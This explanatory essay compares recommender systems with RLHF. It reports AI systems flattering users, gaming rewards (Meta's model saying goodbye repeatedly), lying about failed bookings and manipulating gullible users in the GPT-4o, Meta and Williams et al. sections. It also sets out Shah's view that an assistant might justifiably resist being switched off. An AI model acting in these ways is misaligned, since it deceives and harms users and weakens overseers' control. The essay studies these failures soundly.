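P(i preferred to j) = σ(β(r_i − r_j))

where β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the option with the higher score. Reward models and Bayesian personalised ranking in effect set β to 1. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that recommender research and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) make similar assumptions. Both treat a person as having a stable score for each option and making random errors around it.

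Real choices often violate the assumption of Boltzmann rationality. In the Austrian investment experiment, adding shares to the list made more people choose mixed funds, which the assumption rules out. People may also err consistently in one direction. If contractors tend to prefer answers that sound confident, the reward model will learn to score confident-sounding answers higher.

### Where the two problems differ

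| | Recommender system | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | One user's taste | Pooled judgements of many people |
| Evidence | Mostly choosing and consuming items | Comparing answers |
| Options | A catalogue of existing items | Newly generated outputs |
| Use of the score | Sorts the items | Trains the system that produces the outputs |
| Mistakes | Often visible to the user | Sometimes too hard for the judge to detect |

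A recommender gives an item a different score for each user, while a standard reward model gives an answer to a prompt one score for everybody. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard, this could mean that everyone shared the same standards but picked the better answer only 84 per cent of the time. It could equally mean that on each question 84 per cent of people firmly preferred one answer and 16 per cent the other. A standard reward model treats both as noise around a single score. The contractors were also judging on behalf of the people who wrote the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what those people intended.

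Comparing answers avoids some of the problems with behavioural logs. The InstructGPT contractors saw all the answers they ranked, and none of their rankings were recorded automatically, as a view can be when a video autoplays. But they did not experience the results of their choices. Someone who compares two travel plans for training data takes neither trip, whereas a viewer sees the film. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation the researchers asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. Two reward models trained on comparisons by the same people could therefore differ because those people were given different instructions.

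A recommender can choose badly, but only from the items in its catalogue. A language model can produce answers unlike any that people have compared, and the reward model still scores them. If the reward model has learned that longer answers are usually better, training may produce answers far longer than anyone wants. *Rufus-Air* subtracts a length penalty during this training.

Training on a score can also make a system give nearly everyone the answer that a small majority prefers. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a short answer and 40 per cent a detailed one. The reward model learns to score the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training finds the best balance between reward and the penalty for departing from the original model, it multiplies the original odds of the short answer by exp(0.41/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0.1 and even odds at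 the start, the system gives the short answer 98 per cent of the time. A recommender could show each group what it prefers, but a language model can do so only if users ask for detail in their prompts.

The difference between ranking with a preference model and training on one is a matter of degree. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several generated answers, much as a recommender uses a score to rank items. When the social network X changes a weight in its ranking formula, the new formula applies to the next feed. But if a developer finds a mistake in a reward model, the language model trained on it has already learned the mistake and needs further training.

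The last row of the table matters more as AI systems take on harder work. A viewer can tell that a video bored her, but someone comparing two long programs may miss a fault in both and prefer the one with better explanations. Training then rewards good explanations whether or not the program works. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that checking the result with the same judges shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them, not that their judgements capture what matters. Recommender users also miss some problems, such as a good series they are never shown or a gradual change in their own tastes.

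### Inferring goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from what people do, as recommenders do, instead of asking for comparisons. Instead of looking for actions that maximise a given reward, it starts with the actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, use the example of an expert driver parking a car. The system knows how the car responds to the controls, records what the driver does in each position and calculates

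P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π P(action | situation, R)

where R is a possible reward function, P(R) is its probability before any observations, and Π means multiplying over all the recorded actions. A system that knows the driver's goal could park better than the driver, or park in a street the driver has never seen. A system that merely copied the driver would copy the mistakes as well.

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

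For example, suppose a woman always picks film X over film Y. At least three explanations fit.

| Value of X to her | Value of Y to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the film with the higher value |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the film with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Picks X regardless of value |

A system meant to help her should recommend X in the first case and Y in the second, while in the third it makes no difference. Watching her choose another thousand times would not help, because she would pick X every time under all three explanations. The problem remains if her choices are noisy. If she picks X 73 per cent of the time, the formula for Boltzmann rationality fits both β = 1 with X ahead by 1 point and β = −1 with Y ahead by 1 point, because the data determine only the product of β and the difference in value. Designers of reward models avoid the second answer by assuming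 that β is positive.

Few people consistently choose what they like least, but many do so in particular situations. The inversion problem arises because a log does not identify those situations.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The programs for the first two rows of the table differ only in two signs, so they are almost the same length. The third explanation needs little more than a description of what she does. A realistic explanation would also have to describe her biases in detail, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that such an explanation is longer than the unrealistic ones. If so, choosing the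 shortest explanation would favour a wrong one.

They conclude that designers need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which suggests that they share many such assumptions. Surveys still require these assumptions, because answering a question is also behaviour. Anwar and colleagues made a normative assumption of this kind when they assumed that people give more weight to enrichment in rating a film than in choosing one.

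### When the model of human error is wrong

A system that assumes the wrong kind of error can misjudge what a person cares about, as an example from Steinhardt and Evans shows. Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. One system assumes that she plans well apart from random errors. By the sixth day it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, since a good planner who cared would have started at once. When she writes it, the system infers that her choices were very noisy, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. A second system, which allows that people may give too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

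A system can also be wrong about what people know. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a system that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk.

A system can be wrong about what a person wants and still predict her behaviour accurately. If she does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth, a system that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that models her goal correctly but gets a few of the steps wrong could easily do worse. An engineer who keeps whichever system predicts better would then keep the one that is wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans add that logs from online services leave out much of what people are working towards. A service may record every evening a student spends reading course notes but not the exam she passes.

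Better models of human choice can help. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews competitions to predict which of two gambles people will choose. With data on only 90 pairs of gambles, psychological models tended to beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network outperformed every existing psychological theory, although a mixture of those theories did equally well and needed less data. However, better predictions of choices do not separate preferences from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies even to a system that knows exactly what a person will do in every situation.

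### Systems that stay uncertain

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a system both gain when the person's goal is met, but only she knows what it is. The system assigns probabilities to her possible goals and updates them as she acts, answers questions or corrects it. Deliberate signals mislead a recommender that treats them as ordinary behaviour, but they are useful in this model because the system interprets her actions as partly meant to inform it.

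Suppose an assistant can order a laptop that the customer cannot return. The right laptop is worth 10 points to her, the wrong one is worth −20, and answering a question takes away 1. If the assistant is 70 per cent sure which laptop she wants, ordering immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, while asking first is worth 9. If it is 99 per cent sure, ordering immediately is worth 9.7 points, so it orders without asking. A configurator that uses minimax regret would consider the worst case instead of assigning probabilities.

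The assistant's restraint therefore depends on having the right amount of doubt. If a misunderstanding of how customers behave makes it 99 per cent sure, it will stop asking when it should continue. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want", because they describe a good outcome without explaining how to build the system. He points out that nobody knows how to specify all the goals a person might have, or exactly how her behaviour relates to them. Engineers also lack good methods for handling probabilities over such a large range of goals.

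Such a system might also refuse to let a user switch it off if it were confident that doing so would be bad for her. Shah does not object to this in a correctly specified system, and compares it to parents ignoring an angry toddler's wish that they were dead. But parents usually understand their toddler's interests well, and a designer would need strong evidence that the system understood its user's interests equally well. Shah accepts that the margin for error may be narrow, but doubts that a small mistake would lead a system to infer that people don't mind being killed.

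### Recommenders as a test case

Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argue that work on recommenders could help with more advanced AI because the two share several technical problems, including learning from limited human feedback, understanding goals that people express in words and resisting manipulation. Because recommenders already have billions of users and determined attackers, researchers can quickly find out whether an idea works. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the problem for artificial general intelligence, but said they could imagine the true figure being 0.1 or 90 per cent.

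Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, argue mainly that recommender designers should borrow from alignment research. They found that companies usually identify a problem such as clickbait, train a model to detect it and adjust the ranking. This approach handles problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and a solution can cause a new problem. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They suggest that systems learn people's values interactively, or ask users to look back over a month of recommendations and judge how well these matched their goals. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) likewise treats the choice of objective as a problem that recommenders share with most other AI.

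Shah expects few lessons from recommenders to carry over to advanced AI. In his view, the central problem in alignment is that a system may act deliberately and make plans in situations nobody has seen before, which recommenders do not do. He adds that anyone who wants to help with that problem should work on it directly. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning are a partial exception, because they can learn sequences of actions that bring reward later. But this is still far from planning in an unfamiliar situation, and a system that chooses a sequence of videos has much less freedom than one that writes and runs programs.

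Vendrov and Nixon themselves warn that success with recommenders could create false confidence if the methods stopped working on more capable systems. The differences in the table above suggest where this is most likely. Recommenders are good for studying what feedback means, how people steer a system and whether a system changes its users, because these questions arise with millions of people. They offer much less practice in supervising work that the person judging it cannot check. Their scale is also a weaker reason to study them now that AI assistants have enough users for researchers to study many of these questions on assistants directly.

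### Against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target, even if a system could infer them perfectly. Three of the four researchers, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, had earlier worked on how recommenders change or manipulate preferences. Their first argument is that a single score cannot represent everything people value. Suppose a woman cannot decide between a career in medicine and one in music, and an extra 100 euros a year in medicine would not settle it. A reward model has to give each career a score, but if the scores were equal, the extra money would put medicine ahead, and if they differed, she would already have a preference.

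They also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. Preferences change with the situation and over time, so telling a system to satisfy them does not determine which ones should count. Some preferences, such as a wish to harm someone, are also unacceptable. Combining many people's preferences is also difficult because people disagree about values, and an average hides that disagreement.

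Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can work for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For assistants with a broader role, they propose standards that fit the role and that everyone affected should help negotiate. A recommender might follow standards like those of a good librarian, who helps readers find what they came for and does not exploit a reader's weakness for gambling. A designer could apply such a standard without deciding which of a user's conflicting preferences is the real one.

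A critic can reply that someone still has to find out which standards people accept and how they apply to a particular case. That again requires interpreting what people say and do, which raises many of the same difficulties. Companies could also use standards to impose their own views. Some AI developers now train models with written criteria that resemble role standards in form. GLM-5's criteria for chat, for example, include following instructions and staying consistent over a long conversation. But a developer can write such criteria without consulting anyone outside the company, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on the standards.

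## AI assistants trained on their users' reactions

In standard RLHF, hired judges compare answers to questions that other people asked. A developer whose assistant has millions of users can also train it on how those users react to the answers they receive, much as an operator trains a recommender on its users' behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says developers find this attractive because the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and reactions can help adapt the assistant to each person. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, adds that hired judges may not share ordinary users' priorities.

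These reactions are as ambiguous as the entries in a viewing log.

| Reaction | Obvious reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Taps thumbs up | The answer was good | The answer agreed with her |
| Continues the conversation | She finds it useful | The first answer did not solve her problem |
| Rephrases the request | The assistant misunderstood | The answer helped her see what she really wanted to ask |
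| Edits the assistant's draft | The draft was poor | The draft was good enough to use |
| Comes back the next day | The assistant helped | She has formed a habit |

A hired judge usually ranks several answers to the same question, but a user typically sees only one, so her thumbs up does not show that the answer was better than another. The assistant also has no information about the hired judge, but it has the user's side of the conversation and perhaps a memory of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues consider this information the main reason users' feedback is easier to exploit than hired judges' feedback.

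### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to excessively agree with, flatter or validate its users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links it to models pursuing human approval by making their answers look better to the person judging them without improving them.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

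OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained that OpenAI combines several reward signals in training and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

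Adding a thumbs reward can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even when the primary reward is higher for the honest answer. In an invented example, the primary reward is 0.8 for the honest answer and 0.6 for the flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third.

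OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before users see a model, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If people like flattery, these measures favour a flattering model, so the test was poorly suited to detecting the problem.

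OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so it remains unclear how much of the sycophancy came from that reward rather than the other changes. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings. It is unclear from the preference data entry in Anthropic's 2026 training data summary for Claude Opus 5 whether users' reactions were used.

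### Training on hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 receives one. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point higher share of messages with hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the figure was 5 per cent. The researchers adjusted for first-day use, but cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often.

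The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a heart. Because hearts are very rare, the team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 per cent in the training data. They then trained three versions of a language model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

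| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts in the A/B test | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues say that their method raised hearts by up to 28 per cent while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That increase is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. However, the version that achieved it lost 16 per cent of its helpfulness score, and both versions scored lower on safety. The other version's increase in hearts was smaller, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 19 per cent.

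The model learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, although a goodbye does not make an answer better. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

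The model's tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionable chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Yet across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

### Simulated users who reward harm

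Williams and colleagues studied how far training a model for user approval would change its behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users and judge its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained it to produce more answers like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down. They used four kinds of conversation and designed the simulated users so that harmful answers could win approval.

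| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to give in to a temptation, such as drugs | Encourage the user |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim success or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the negative consequences |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

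The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then changed the conversations about temptation so that most users rewarded good advice and only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement. The background notes for the 2 per cent suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The model learned to encourage these users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It could still learn to single out the 2 per cent when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

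To see why training favours this, suppose 1,000 people talk to the assistant and 20 of them are exploitable. Good advice wins approval from 70 per cent of the other 980 users and 20 per cent of the exploitable ones, so 690 people approve if everyone gets good advice. Encouragement wins approval from 10 per cent of the other users and 90 per cent of the exploitable ones, so 116 approve if everyone gets encouragement. If the assistant encourages only the exploitable users and gives the others good advice, 704 approve. An A/B test comparing this with good advice for everyone would show approval rising from 69.0 to 70.4 per cent. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with an exploitable user.

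One of the two main remedies the researchers tried was adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Those tests were also poor at detecting this behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

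The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour.

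No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four set-ups, the advice on harmful actions, was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but it did not measure how many users do. It also shows that models can learn to manipulate users while optimising only one or two turns ahead, since a single message could both influence the user and win the thumbs up.

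### What agreeable assistants do to people

Studies have compared how much people like an assistant with how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by testing 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

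The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic assistant or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. An earlier version of the research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that they rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher.

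In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit readers had judged the person in their position to be wrong. The effects were larger, and did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Labelling advice as AI-written may therefore offer little protection.

The live experiment could not establish who was right in each conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to feel vindicated. It also compared two assistants, and part of the difference in results could come from the second making people doubt themselves. In the imagined conflicts, readers' verdicts provide an outside but fallible standard. All three experiments measured what people intended to do after brief exposure, not whether they apologised.

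In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. This let them vary warmth in steps while leaving the rest of the model nearly unchanged.

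At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people felt sadder when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions, and felt less understood. The warm versions were no more helpful than the cold ones, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people can keep wanting an experience even as they like it less.

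People found the moderately warm versions most appealing and were also most likely to become attached to them. A developer who tuned warmth for the best ratings would therefore end up near the level that made people most attached. Early ratings would also overstate how much people would like the assistant a month later. Results from a survey asking whether users expected to return could favour versions that create attachment, since warm versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship.

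Other research suggests that agreeable assistants can affect relationships between people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases its main finding, stated in the title, on five experiments with 3,075 people about advice on personal situations. One of the experiments followed people over time. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained use of AI companions predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. That study did not randomly assign people to use companions, so the result may instead reflect lonely people using them more.

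Some results are positive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being than students who didn't. It also cites a study in which daily texting with an AI reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned student. Whether a companion helps may depend on its purpose and on what it replaces.

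### Inferring motives from an activity log

An assistant that can see more of a person's life might rely less on immediate approval. Some assistants remember earlier conversations, and researchers have built others that watch everything on a user's screen. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use such records to address the inversion problem. They want an assistant to understand why a user does something, so that it doesn't merely help the user do more of it.

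The method has three layers. In the first, software takes screenshots and a language model turns them into factual observations, such as "she rewrote the paragraph in her own tone". In the second, another model groups observations that conflict or recur and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can support several motives. The third layer groups motives from different days in the same way, which helps separate lasting patterns from the events of a single day.

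Nine people recorded at least four days of computer use and rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. The table compares the inferred motives with statements from an existing method that mostly reports facts and preferences.

| Question | Inferred motives | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal who I am, not just what I do? | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is it accurate? | 1.30 | 1.72 |

Zhao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy and say that the gain in depth therefore did not reduce it, but a study of nine people could easily have missed a real loss. People also tend to recognise themselves in general statements about personality. Asking each participant to rate statements written about somebody else would show how much of the apparent accuracy came from this tendency.

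Another 12 people rated actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks. For one user's report on social media, an assistant that knew only the task suggested an outline. An assistant that also had her inferred motives suggested small steps with planned breaks, because the user's log showed her switching between websites when she felt unsure. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated actions based on inferred motives 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based on the task alone. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is modest evidence that knowing motives helps, although participants mostly judged proposals, not results weeks later.

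The mistakes show where the method adds assumptions. It correctly identified that one man's cooking with friends competed with his research, but it classed this as a problem. He agreed that they competed but did not think he should cook less. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here, since no number of screenshots could establish which activity he ought to give up. The statements about another participant described her during spring break and did not fit how she saw herself the rest of the year.

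A profile of a person's motives could also help a system win that person's approval. Zhao and colleagues list surveillance and persuasion among the risks, and a simulated assistant studied by Williams and colleagues used personal details to decide whom to encourage. The evidence on memory alone is less worrying. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, access to past conversations did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant.

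### Writing what wins approval

The GPT-4o update resembles a recommender that gives too much weight to clicks. In both cases, a company rewards an immediate reaction and then judges the result by similar reactions. Meta chose hearts because they were linked with retention, which is like choosing a survey question because it predicts return visits. Much of what recommender operators have learned therefore applies to assistants, including the need to ask people later whether they were glad of what they got.

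The main difference is that a recommender selects from existing items, while an assistant can write whatever wins the user's approval. After a woman quarrels with her sister, a recommender might show her an article that sides with younger siblings. An assistant can use the details she supplies to tell her that she was right in this particular quarrel. That answer may appear only once, so other readers cannot report it as they could a misleading video.

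This also makes individual faults harder to remove. If a recommender's operator demotes clickbait, the system has to choose from the rest of the catalogue, at least until creators find another way to attract clicks. In the booking experiment, the language model developed a substitute behaviour by itself during training. If a developer penalised goodbyes in Meta's assistant, it might start giving compliments instead, because the reward for hearts would remain.

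An assistant can, however, ask about a person's purpose when it matters. Before discussing the quarrel, it could ask the woman whether she wants comfort or an outside opinion. If she asks for an outside opinion and then gives a critical answer a thumbs down, the developer can at least weigh that rating against her earlier request.
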